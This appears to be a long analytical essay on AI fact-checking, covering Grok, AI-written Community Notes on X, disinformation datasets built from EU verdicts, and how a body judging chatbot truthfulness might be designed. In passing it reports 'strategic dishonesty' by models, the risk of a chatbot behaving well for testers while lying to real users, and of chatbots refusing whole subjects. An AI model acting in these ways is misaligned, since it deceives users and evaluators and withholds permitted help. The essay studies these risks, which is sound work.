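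Breaking news is harder still, because reliable evidence may not exist yet. The Star's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025) reports that people who asked chatbots to verify rumours during the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan often got more falsehoods. The following month, DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) documented inaccurate and contradictory answers from Grok. The chatbot gave different users opposite answers about the same AI-generated video of a ruined airport. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) found a mixed record in the 2026 war with Iran. Grok missed some manipulated images, and some of its correct answers cited professional fact-checkers.

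People believe these answers. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and his co-authors found that AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks did in other studies. But Republicans and Democrats reacted differently when they knew that the answer came from Grok. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues) also found that people believed true headlines less after an AI model had wrongly called them false.

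### When AI writes the notes

Since September 2025, X has let outsiders connect AI programs that propose Community Notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had set out the principle that both people and AI may write notes but only people may rate them.

X's own program, the Community Writer, has become the largest author of notes. Miller and colleagues describe how it works. One model picks posts likely to end up with a note. Two versions of Grok research each post and draft notes, and other models discard drafts that raters probably won't like. After the program proposes a note, another model checks the early ratings every minute and deletes notes that are rated poorly.

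In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those X showed, while using only 22% of the volunteers' ratings. It often writes notes on posts that people had not written notes for. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had no human-written note at all, and 30% had no AI-written note.

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) describes a three-month trial of the researchers' own AI note writer on X. The trial compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Politically moderate raters approved of the AI notes about ten percentage points more often than the human ones. The advantage was smaller among right-leaning raters, and small or absent on posts about AI-generated content. X still showed a smaller share of the AI notes (13%) than of the human ones (18%), apparently because its rules made the AI wait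 until users had flagged a post, so the AI notes arrived later and collected fewer ratings.

Both papers measure whether raters liked the notes, not how many were true. This matters more for AI than for volunteers, because X trained one version of Grok on what raters had previously found helpful. If raters tend to trust a neutral tone and a respectable link, the model will learn to provide both, even when the link doesn't support the note. For posts with pictures or video, X partly guards against this with a filter that compares screenshots of the sources with the post.

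Fewer people may also be available to catch such mistakes. Indicator's *Grok is this true?* describes research by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who found that note requests, active contributors, new notes and ratings all declined in the three months after Grok's launch on X, compared with the earlier trend.

### Official verdicts as training data

AI models can also learn their verdicts from a government. Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2024) built *EUvsDisinfo*, a dataset of 18,249 articles in 42 languages, from the EU unit's database. They labelled an article "disinformation" if the unit had listed it, and "trustworthy" if the unit had linked to it in a rebuttal. They checked a sample of the rebuttal links for disinformation, but did not check the unit's verdicts on the listed articles.

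The unit lists articles that it considers false and in line with pro-Kremlin messaging, and it has sometimes applied the first criterion loosely. The dataset therefore has plenty of examples of two kinds of article and very few of the other two:

| | Pro-Kremlin message | No pro-Kremlin message |
|---|---|---|
| False | Labelled "disinformation" | Mostly missing |
| True | Mostly missing, or wrongly labelled "disinformation" | Labelled "trustworthy" |

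A classifier trained on this dataset can score well by recognising the message without learning anything about falsehood. Researchers would have to test it on articles from the two missing groups to find out whether it has done this.

A program can also use an article's language as a shortcut. In the part of the dataset that Leite and colleagues used for their experiments, 6% of the English articles and 92% of the Russian ones were labeled "disinformation". A program that called every English article trustworthy and every Russian one disinformation would be right more than 90% of the time. To guard against this, Leite and colleagues scored each language separately and gave both labels equal weight. Such a program would then score about 0.48. Their simplest model scored 0.49 in both languages, so it had learned almost nothing more. Their best model averaged 0.83 across languages, so it had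 clearly learned something else, but that could still be the topics and style of Sputnik and RT, the two Russian state outlets that supplied over a quarter of the "disinformation".

Other researchers have used the unit's verdicts to grade AI models. In *PCoT*, Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2025) collected about 400 English articles from the EU database and its rebuttals. They added no labels of their own because the unit had already evaluated the articles. If one of the unit's labels is wrong, a model that judges the article correctly loses a point. For a second dataset, they had two people assess every article independently, and the two agreed on 87% of them.

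Labels can also remain in datasets and models after they are retracted. The copy by Leite and colleagues ends in August 2023. If the EU unit withdraws an older entry from its website, the entry will remain in the copy, and a model already trained on the copy won't change until someone retrains it. The three Dutch entries were gone by 2018, so they are presumably not in this copy. But a newspaper that wins a retraction today would have to track down every dataset and model that had used the original verdict.

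A label on one article can even spread to a whole outlet. *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) tested a blocklist of propaganda websites that drew partly on the dataset by Leite and colleagues. It used 2,183 search results in nine languages, which the researchers' own annotators had read and labelled. The blocklist found only 35% of the documents that supported a Russian propaganda narrative, and 57% of the documents it flagged did not support one. GPT-5.4, which read the documents, found 69% of those that supported a narrative, and 27% of its flags were wrong.

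The annotators for SWARM recorded whether a document supported a particular narrative, such as the claim that sanctions mainly hurt Europe, without judging whether it was false. This approach is more honest because it doesn't present agreement with Moscow as falsehood, but the label is still hard to apply. The annotators' agreement was moderate, at 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and their most common mistake was treating a document that raised a narrative as endorsing it. The smaller AI models made the same mistake, and De Gelderlander accused the EU unit of making it too.

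### One model, many users

Suppose 1,000 people check the same rumour, and each checker has a 10% chance of being wrong. If everyone uses a different checker and the checkers' mistakes are independent, about 100 people get the wrong answer. If they all ask one model that gives everybody the same answer, there is a 90% chance that nobody is misled and a 10% chance that all 1,000 are. The average is 100 people in both cases. But people who used different checkers can compare answers and notice that something is wrong, while comparing won't reveal a mistake to people who asked the same model, because their answers all match.

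Grok's contradictory answers about the airport show that real chatbots are less uniform than this. Human fact-checkers aren't fully independent either, because they read each other's work. But copies of one model share the same training, so they are much more likely than people are to make the same mistakes.

Asking several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three models are each wrong about 10% of claims and the majority decides:

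| How the three models' errors are related | Majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| Independent | 2.8% |
| Half of each model's errors are common to all three | 5.8% |
| Identical | 10% |

Models from different companies aren't necessarily independent. The companies train on much of the same text, and their chatbots may find the same web pages when they search. That is probably why several leading chatbots repeated the same Russian fabrications about France. Two of the five systems tested in May 2026 were the same Gemini model, with and without web search.

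Researchers can measure whether two models' errors are independent by giving both models claims with known answers and counting how often both are wrong. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 1% of claims. If both are wrong on 6%, the second model adds little. Errors are most likely to be independent when the models use different evidence, such as official statistics for one and reports from local journalists for the other.

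On X, Grok and Community Notes are becoming less independent of each other. Someone who doubts Grok's answer may look for a Community Note and find one that Grok also wrote. The volunteers who approved the note are then the only independent check, and X rewards them for agreeing with each other.

### Who can check or challenge the verdict?

Outsiders can audit Community Notes better than almost any other arbiter of truth, because X publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring code. Wack and Warren confirmed from the code that X never displays a note saying a post is accurate, however many people find the note helpful. Volunteers had written 2,981 such notes on the posts in Wack and Warren's sample, and none appeared. X has said it plans to change this rule. It has also published the Community Writer's code and prompts, so critics can examine the instructions it follows, but not why it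 made a particular mistake.

A user can ask X for an additional review of a note on their post, and more volunteers then rate the note. Nobody has to consider the user's evidence or give reasons. X usually locks a note's status two weeks after someone writes it, even if better evidence turns up later.

Grok's replies on X are public, so researchers can collect and test them. But only 30% of the answers in Wack and Warren's sample named a source or gave a link. Most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches, which gives readers nothing to check. Answers in private chats are even harder to audit because outsiders never see them.

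If Grok wrongly labels a post false, the person who posted it can reply with better evidence and may get a different answer, but people who read the first answer won't necessarily see the second.

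## How should a body that judges AI truthfulness be designed?

A body that judges whether AI systems tell the truth should start with questions that have checkable answers, publish its evidence, and let chatbots disagree with official sources as long as they make the disagreement clear. Evans and colleagues proposed much of this in 2021. The record of government counter-disinformation units supports most of their safeguards and suggests two more: random checks of the body's verdicts, and expiry dates for those verdicts. It also gives some good reasons not to create a single central body.

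### Why judge truthfulness and not honesty?

Evans and colleagues distinguish between two qualities that people often confuse. For any statement *S*:

- **Truthful:** if the system states *S*, then *S* is true.
- **Honest:** if the system states *S*, then the system believes *S*.

A chatbot that has picked up a common myth and repeats it may be honest, but it isn't truthful.

A chatbot should be judged on whether its statements are true, even though we often judge people on whether they believe what they say. Nobody can reliably tell what a chatbot believes, or whether it believes anything. A company that wanted its chatbot to deceive customers could build one whose workings are hard to interpret. Training could also teach a chatbot to believe whatever is profitable. If a hat seller's chatbot believes that its hats block almost all ultraviolet light when they don't, it can pass an honesty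 test while misleading customers. To test its truthfulness, a judge only has to measure how much ultraviolet light the hats block.

Researchers have since made some progress on reading models' beliefs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reports that they can sometimes tell from a model's internal workings what it treats as true. When they can't, honesty is "operationally undefined". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that leading models now hallucinate less, but that researchers have observed "strategic dishonesty", where a model gives false information because it helps achieve some goal. A model that is nearly always accurate and lies only when that helps it achieve a goal would get an excellent average score. A body should therefore look for dishonesty where it can, and Evans and colleagues agree that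 honesty tests are a useful addition.

*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) argues that current AI systems can't lie, because lying requires knowing the truth. It concludes that people should direct their claims at the organisations that run the systems. Because a chatbot can't pay a fine, that advice is sound even if the argument about lying is wrong.

### What makes a falsehood negligent?

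A negligent falsehood is a statement that an AI system of its time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. The judge has to decide how likely the statement was to be false and whether an AI system of that time could have known this.

In the first decision, a statement that is 60% likely to be true can still fail if the chatbot presents it as certain. For the second, Evans and colleagues would have the judge consider what other AI systems can do. If the judge considered only the chatbot that made the statement, a company could escape blame by releasing a weak one.

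In one version of the test, human evaluators and a group of benchmark AI systems each score the statement's accuracy from 0 to 1. The statement is negligent only if both scores fall below a set threshold. The standard rises over time because newer benchmark systems detect more falsehoods.

Ambiguous statements get a score weighted by how listeners interpret them. Suppose a chatbot says Everest is the world's biggest mountain. If 90% of listeners take this to mean the tallest, which is true, and 10% take it to mean the largest by volume, which is false, the statement scores 0.9. Singapore's courts are much stricter, since they uphold a correction order if just one reasonable meaning is false.

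Evans and colleagues also want severe falsehoods to count for much more than small ones. They suggest measuring severity as (1 − accuracy)^*a*, where a higher *a* puts more weight on the worst statements. Two statements with an accuracy of 0.5 count as much as one complete falsehood when *a* is 1, but it takes eight when *a* is 3.

### Certification and adjudication

Certification tests a whole AI system, usually before release, while adjudication judges a single statement after someone has challenged it. They have different needs and weaknesses:

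| | Certification | Adjudication |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Full access to the system, and assurance that the company releases the version it submitted | A record of the statement and its context, and the capacity to handle many complaints |
| What it misses | Errors that appear only in real conversations | Errors that nobody notices or reports |
| Main dangers | Certifiers may block new designs they don't understand, or demand "brainwashed" systems | Whoever controls it can censor individual claims |

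Before AI systems are released in China, the government tests them far more thoroughly for political acceptability than for accuracy, which shows that the danger of "brainwashed" systems is real. It doesn't show that every certifier will behave this way, because the Chinese government never claimed to be testing only for truth.

Several American states are now setting up something like certification. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a new kind of licensed expert body that checks AI systems against set criteria. A California law passed in September 2026 lets such organisations earn an official designation, but doesn't require AI companies to use them. Connecticut's pilot programme can select up to five of these organisations. Illinois will require annual outside audits of large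 frontier developers from 2028.

These laws and proposals mostly concern catastrophic risks, not everyday false statements, but a truthfulness certifier would face the same practical problems. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and use that the evaluators tested, so a new version needs a new review. Users also have no easy way to tell whether they are talking to the certified version. Evans and colleagues suggest occasional audits, and revoking the certificate of any company that replaces the certified system with another.

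### How capture happens, and how to resist it

A government could begin to capture the body by appointing sympathetic judges who make political rulings. If later judges follow those rulings as precedent, or the body trains AI judges on them, the bias would outlast that government. Mistakes can already spread this way without anyone intending it, as when researchers train classifiers on East StratCom's verdicts and the classifiers reproduce its errors.

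Evans and colleagues propose three main safeguards. The most important is that an AI system may express almost any opinion if it adds a suitable caveat. It could argue that the earth is flat, provided it admits that almost every scientist disagrees. They regard a ban on expressing an opinion even with caveats as a warning sign. However, a skilled deceiver can persuade people despite a caveat, and people may stop reading caveats if every answer has one.

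They also want evidence to outweigh precedent. Judges would mark many verdicts as provisional and keep reviewing them, and could reverse a penalty if a statement turned out to be true.

Finally, they suggest having several judging bodies, or a decentralised one modelled on Wikipedia or on prediction markets, where people bet on what will turn out to be true. They acknowledge that having more bodies raises the risk that somebody captures at least one. Suppose there are five, each with an independent 10% chance of capture. There is a 41% chance that at least one is captured, but only a 0.9% chance that a majority are. Having several bodies therefore protects well against capture if punishing a company requires a majority of them, but poorly if any one can do it alone. If the same minister appoints the members of all five, their risks aren't independent and the protection largely disappears.

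### What the government units' record suggests

The best results came from narrow questions. State election officials got Grok's ballot deadlines corrected, while Missouri's attorney general apparently achieved nothing with his complaint about how chatbots ranked presidents. A new body should probably begin with subjects like voting dates and medicine doses. Two cases don't prove that it must stay with these subjects, and many harmful falsehoods concern contested ones. The body will have to judge the answers themselves. France's method of judging behaviour won't help much, because a chatbot that gives the wrong dose isn't concealing its identity.

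The body should also be independent of the executive. India's fact-check unit would have judged criticism of the government that ran it, and the US Energy Department decides for itself whether a vendor's chatbot is truthful. Preventing ministers from appointing or dismissing judges on their own would reduce this conflict of interest. These cases don't show that independent judges would make fewer mistakes, because nobody has compared their error rates with those of government judges. The body should be independent of AI companies too. Kalkar and colleagues point out that evaluators usually work at a company's invitation or are paid by it, which lets the company control the terms. They want to separate those who pay for evaluations from those who conduct them.

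Harsh penalties may lead companies to withhold content instead of making it more accurate. Opponents of India's rule expected platforms to delete disputed posts rather than risk losing their legal immunity, and an AI company threatened with penalties could similarly train its chatbot to refuse whole subjects. The courts stopped India's rule before it operated, so the opponents' prediction was never tested. It is still a good reason for the body to start by publishing its findings, to count refusals as well as errors, and to leave fines to courts.

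When a law professor asked East StratCom how it defined disinformation, the unit had no documents to show. X publishes the code for Community Notes, so researchers could confirm that notes calling a post accurate never appear. Publishing a method helps outsiders find its flaws, but it doesn't ensure that anyone fixes them. If a body that tests AI publishes its questions, companies can train their models on those questions. The body could announce its rules in advance and release the questions only after using them.

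East StratCom listed articles without giving their publishers a chance to reply. Notifying an AI company about a disputed answer would take little effort, but the company may not care much about that answer. The body should therefore also accept evidence from outsiders who may care a great deal, such as a scientist whose research a chatbot has summarised.

Appeals to outside judges can also catch errors that a minister missed. Singapore's Court of Appeal cancelled half of a correction order nearly 22 months after the minister issued it, though one partial reversal is little evidence of how many other orders were wrong. Because a ruling can take that long, companies probably shouldn't have to change a model before an appeal ends, unless waiting could seriously hurt someone.

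Defenders and critics of East StratCom argued over its error rate, which a random audit could have estimated from a few hundred verdicts. If a share *e* of all verdicts are wrong, the chance that reviewers find no errors in *n* randomly chosen verdicts is (1 − *e*)^*n*. For an error rate of 1% and 300 verdicts, that chance is about 5%, so reviewers who found no errors could be fairly confident that the true rate was below 1%. To find misses, they would also need to sample statements that the body had approved or ignored. None of the government units appears to have published such an audit, so we don't know how well one would work in practice.

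An expiry date on a ruling forces a body to review it. With a 30-day limit, Facebook would have had to reconsider its ban on claims that Covid-19 was man-made more than two months before it lifted the ban. Facebook might still have renewed the ban, since a review does not guarantee a better decision.

The body itself should also have an expiry date, because repeal can be slow. Malaysia's new government needed 20 months to repeal its predecessor's fake news law. But a later government brought back a similar offence under emergency powers, so an expiry date can't stop politicians determined to have such a law.

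### A chatbot says that Covid-19 is airborne

Evans and colleagues briefly mention the difficulty of using AI to tell people in mid-2020 that Covid-19 was airborne. The case is a useful test because the official position turned out to be wrong, and we know how long it took to change.

On 28 March 2020 the WHO tweeted that Covid-19 "is NOT airborne" and described the opposite view as misinformation, according to *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022). The next day, the WHO stated in *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020) that the virus spreads mainly through droplets and contact. In early July more than 200 scientists published an open letter arguing that people also release the virus in particles small enough to travel long distances in the air.

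The WHO answered on 9 July in *Transmission of SARS-CoV-2* (2020). It maintained that airborne spread "has not been demonstrated" outside certain medical procedures, but accepted that short-range spread through tiny particles in crowded, badly ventilated rooms "cannot be ruled out".

Suppose that on 10 July a chatbot tells somebody, "Covid-19 is airborne." This claim is hard to judge partly because "airborne" can mean different things. The WHO used the word for particles that remain infectious over long distances and times, but the user probably wanted to know whether people could catch Covid by breathing the air in a room. *An integrated airborne transmission risk assessment model for respiratory viruses* explains that the WHO has since widened its definition to include inhaling the virus at short range.

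**A body that defers to official sources** would rule that the chatbot's statement is false. Real institutions worked this way. YouTube told the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news outlet, that it banned medical misinformation that contradicted health authorities on how Covid spreads. On 13 July, Fact-Check Ghana's *WHO has NOT Confirmed COVID-19 to be Airborne* (2020) rated a WhatsApp message misleading after checking what WHO officials had said. The WHO had indeed not confirmed airborne spread, but a hurried reader could easily have concluded that the virus wasn't airborne.

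Such a body corrects itself only after its source does. The WHO described spread through aerosols (tiny floating particles) as important on 30 April 2021, almost ten months after the chatbot's answer, and didn't plainly call the virus airborne on its website until December 2021. Jimenez and colleagues note that the WHO didn't highlight these changes in press conferences, so the body would also have had to notice them itself.

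Choosing another official source might not have helped. PolitiFact reports that the CDC posted a warning about airborne particles on Friday 18 September 2020 and had removed it by Monday, saying it had posted the warning in error. A body that followed the CDC would have changed its verdict twice in about three days.

**A body that weighs evidence** could have reached the right answer much sooner, but the result would have depended on who weighed it. The WHO did weigh evidence from outbreaks at a choir practice, in restaurants and in fitness classes, but thought that droplets and contaminated surfaces could also explain them. Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Contandriopoulos (2021), in *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game*, observe that most members of the WHO's expert group on infection control were hospital clinicians. Aerosol scientists, who study how particles move through air,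 had little influence. Greenhalgh took part in this dispute and co-wrote the paper by Jimenez, so the two papers aren't independent, but later research has largely supported their side on how the virus spreads.

The negligent-falsehood test might not have protected the chatbot. A statement fails the test only if the expert panel and the benchmark AI systems both score it below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.4 and the benchmark systems, which have learned mostly from official advice, give the chatbot's statement 0.2. The statement passes if a mixed panel of clinicians and aerosol scientists gives it 0.6. But if the panel has only clinicians and gives it 0.3, it counts as a negligent falsehood, because the benchmark systems have learned the same mistake the clinicians are making.

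A body of this kind can correct itself as soon as it receives better evidence. In Quebec, a nurses' union asked a labour tribunal on 10 July 2020 for masks that protect against airborne particles. After hearing experts from both sides, the tribunal ruled for the nurses in March 2021, before the WHO acknowledged that aerosols were important. This suggests that a fair hearing can reach the right answer before an official source does, although the ruling took eight months and 109 health professionals publicly disputed it. Fact-checkers can be quicker. In September 2020, Poynter shared a fact-check that had reviewed the science and found many signs of possible airborne spread (Poynter 2020).

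**A body that only checks whether the chatbot stated its uncertainty** would object to "Covid-19 is airborne" as too confident, and would object to the WHO's tweet that Covid-19 is not airborne for the same reason.

| Chatbot's answer in July 2020 | Defers to official sources | Weighs evidence | Checks stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Covid-19 is airborne." | False | Depends on the panel | Too confident |
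| "Covid-19 may well be airborne, but the WHO says this hasn't been demonstrated." | Possibly misleading | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| "Covid-19 is not airborne." | Acceptable | Probably too confident | Too confident |

This last body has no verdict about the virus to retract. But it must weigh evidence to decide when the question is settled, and if it never decides, it will still be demanding caveats years later. It could also approve a dangerous answer, such as "Drinking bleach may cure Covid-19, though doctors disagree."

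The best design would combine the last two methods. For questions that relevant experts seriously dispute, the body would check only whether the chatbot describes the dispute fairly. If someone challenges the verdict or it expires, a panel with several kinds of expertise would look at the evidence. The weak point is deciding which disputes are serious, because anyone can collect signatures for an open letter. The panel would have to ask whether the signatories have studied the subject and offered evidence that others can check.

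### Where the comparison with government units fails

A tester can ask a chatbot the same question thousands of times, whereas a newspaper publishes an article only once. The tester can therefore measure how often the chatbot is wrong instead of arguing about one answer. If the chatbot gives a false answer once in 1,000 tries on average, the tester needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing one. The tester can also reword the question, or ask the chatbot whether a day of independent research would change the user's mind. Evans and colleagues call this kind of follow-up "truthfulness amplification". But they warn that a chatbot might behave well with automated testers and lie to real people, so a body would need to check some real conversations, with the users' consent.

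An AI system's speech may also have weaker legal protection than a person's, though a company can claim that a rule about its chatbot restricts the company's own speech. Evans and colleagues point out that restricting AI speech still leaves people free to propose new ideas. But in July 2020, a rule that silenced the chatbot would have left aerosol scientists free to speak and made it harder for millions of users to hear about their evidence.

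A correction can do much more good or harm when it changes a model than when it changes a database. After the Dutch dispute, East StratCom removed three entries from a database. If a company retrains its chatbot after a verdict, the chatbot may answer differently every time anyone asks about the subject. Retraining could correct a wrong medicine dose for every user, but if the verdict is wrong, it could remove a true answer for all of them and might make the chatbot evasive about related subjects too. For disputed verdicts, it would be safer to add a temporary note to the answer, because the company can delete the note in minutes.

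A company can change a chatbot's training, and therefore its answers, without users being able to tell. Even a fair ruling may therefore concern a model that nobody uses any more. Companies could publish a dated record of significant changes and the reasons for them, including requests from governments. Independent testers could ask each chatbot the same public set of questions every week and publish the answers. This would show when an answer had changed, though not why, so the testers would know when to ask the company for an explanation.

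### The case against any such body

Someone could accept every safeguard described here and still oppose a central body, because the people who design it won't control it forever. Malaysian police used a fake news law to investigate the leader of the opposition days before he won an election, and a government would have much more to gain from controlling a body with power over chatbots. Compliance may also cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, which would leave users with fewer chatbots to compare.

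AI models may also answer some questions more accurately than the judges can. Evans and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a group of human experts could outperform AI on almost all questions, but that is a much less safe assumption now. If the judges can't check a claim, they must either penalize the chatbot for something that may be true or allow any claim of that kind. They could use other AI systems to help, but those systems may make the same errors.

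*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) warns that stricter accuracy rules could make people more likely to trust misinformation. It points out that "accuracy" often means agreement with a chosen set of reference facts. In July 2020 those facts could easily have included the WHO's position, in which case a chatbot that repeated the WHO's error about the virus would have counted as accurate.

Trust can also grow faster than accuracy. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers are false and users believe half of what it says, so they believe a falsehood 5% of the time. After certification, only 6% of its answers are false, but users believe 95% of what it says, so they believe a falsehood 5.7% of the time. The chatbot is more accurate but misleads people more often. However, the share of all answers that are both true and believed rises from 45% to 89%, which may well outweigh the small increase in false beliefs,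 depending on how harmful the false answers are.

Evans and colleagues answer the general objection by arguing that some rules about AI falsehoods will develop whether or not anyone plans them, so it is better to plan carefully. They are right that rules are coming, since governments have already written some. This is a reason to think about standards, but it doesn't show that one central body should apply them.

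### Courts, private certifiers and published measurements

Courts already have several of the features a new body would need. They are separate from the executive, hear both sides, give reasons and allow appeals. They can also hold a company responsible for what its chatbot says without deciding whether the chatbot has intentions. But they can act only when somebody has a legal claim, and when a chatbot misdescribes how a virus spreads, nobody has a claim as personal as Mark Walters's. A legislature could let consumer groups sue over repeated, serious falsehoods in narrow fields such as medicine doses. Lawsuits would still be slow, and would usually come only after some harm had been done.

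Competing private certifiers would spread the power to judge among several organisations. If one became political or careless, companies and users could turn to another. But companies could also shop around for the most lenient certifier. Kalkar and colleagues report that developers have restricted evaluators' access and given them very little time, and that publishing evaluators' findings already causes tension. To prevent shopping around, an intermediary could collect the fees and choose the certifier.

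*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) supports independent certification but argues that a technically sound certificate achieves little unless markets and institutions act on it. A hospital might refuse to buy an uncertified chatbot, for example. The paper also discusses the objections that organisations may not yet be able to measure what certification requires, and that regulation may be more legitimate than a voluntary scheme. Both objections apply strongly to truthfulness, where even professional fact-checkers often disagree about the harder cases.

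The least intrusive option is to publish measurements without a verdict on the chatbot. A testing group could report that a chatbot gave wrong answers to 3% of 2,000 questions about medicine doses and refused to answer another 11%, and release the questions, the answers and its evidence. Evans and colleagues similarly suggest that independent testers try to get AI systems to state falsehoods and publicise the results, much as consumer groups test products.

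The testers would still have to decide which answers are right. But anyone who disputed 20 of the 2,000 questions could drop them and recalculate the score, which nobody can do with a "pass" or "fail". A mistake would also do less harm, because no company would have to change its model. Several groups could measure the same chatbot without permission from a government or the developer, as NewsGuard did when it tested leading chatbots on Russian fabrications.

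Published measurements of chatbot accuracy are the safest place to start, even though companies could ignore them and journalists would probably turn them into rankings that most readers treat as verdicts. The measurements would show which subjects chatbots get wrong most often and where competent testers disagree. A government would need to know both before giving anyone the power to punish a false answer.
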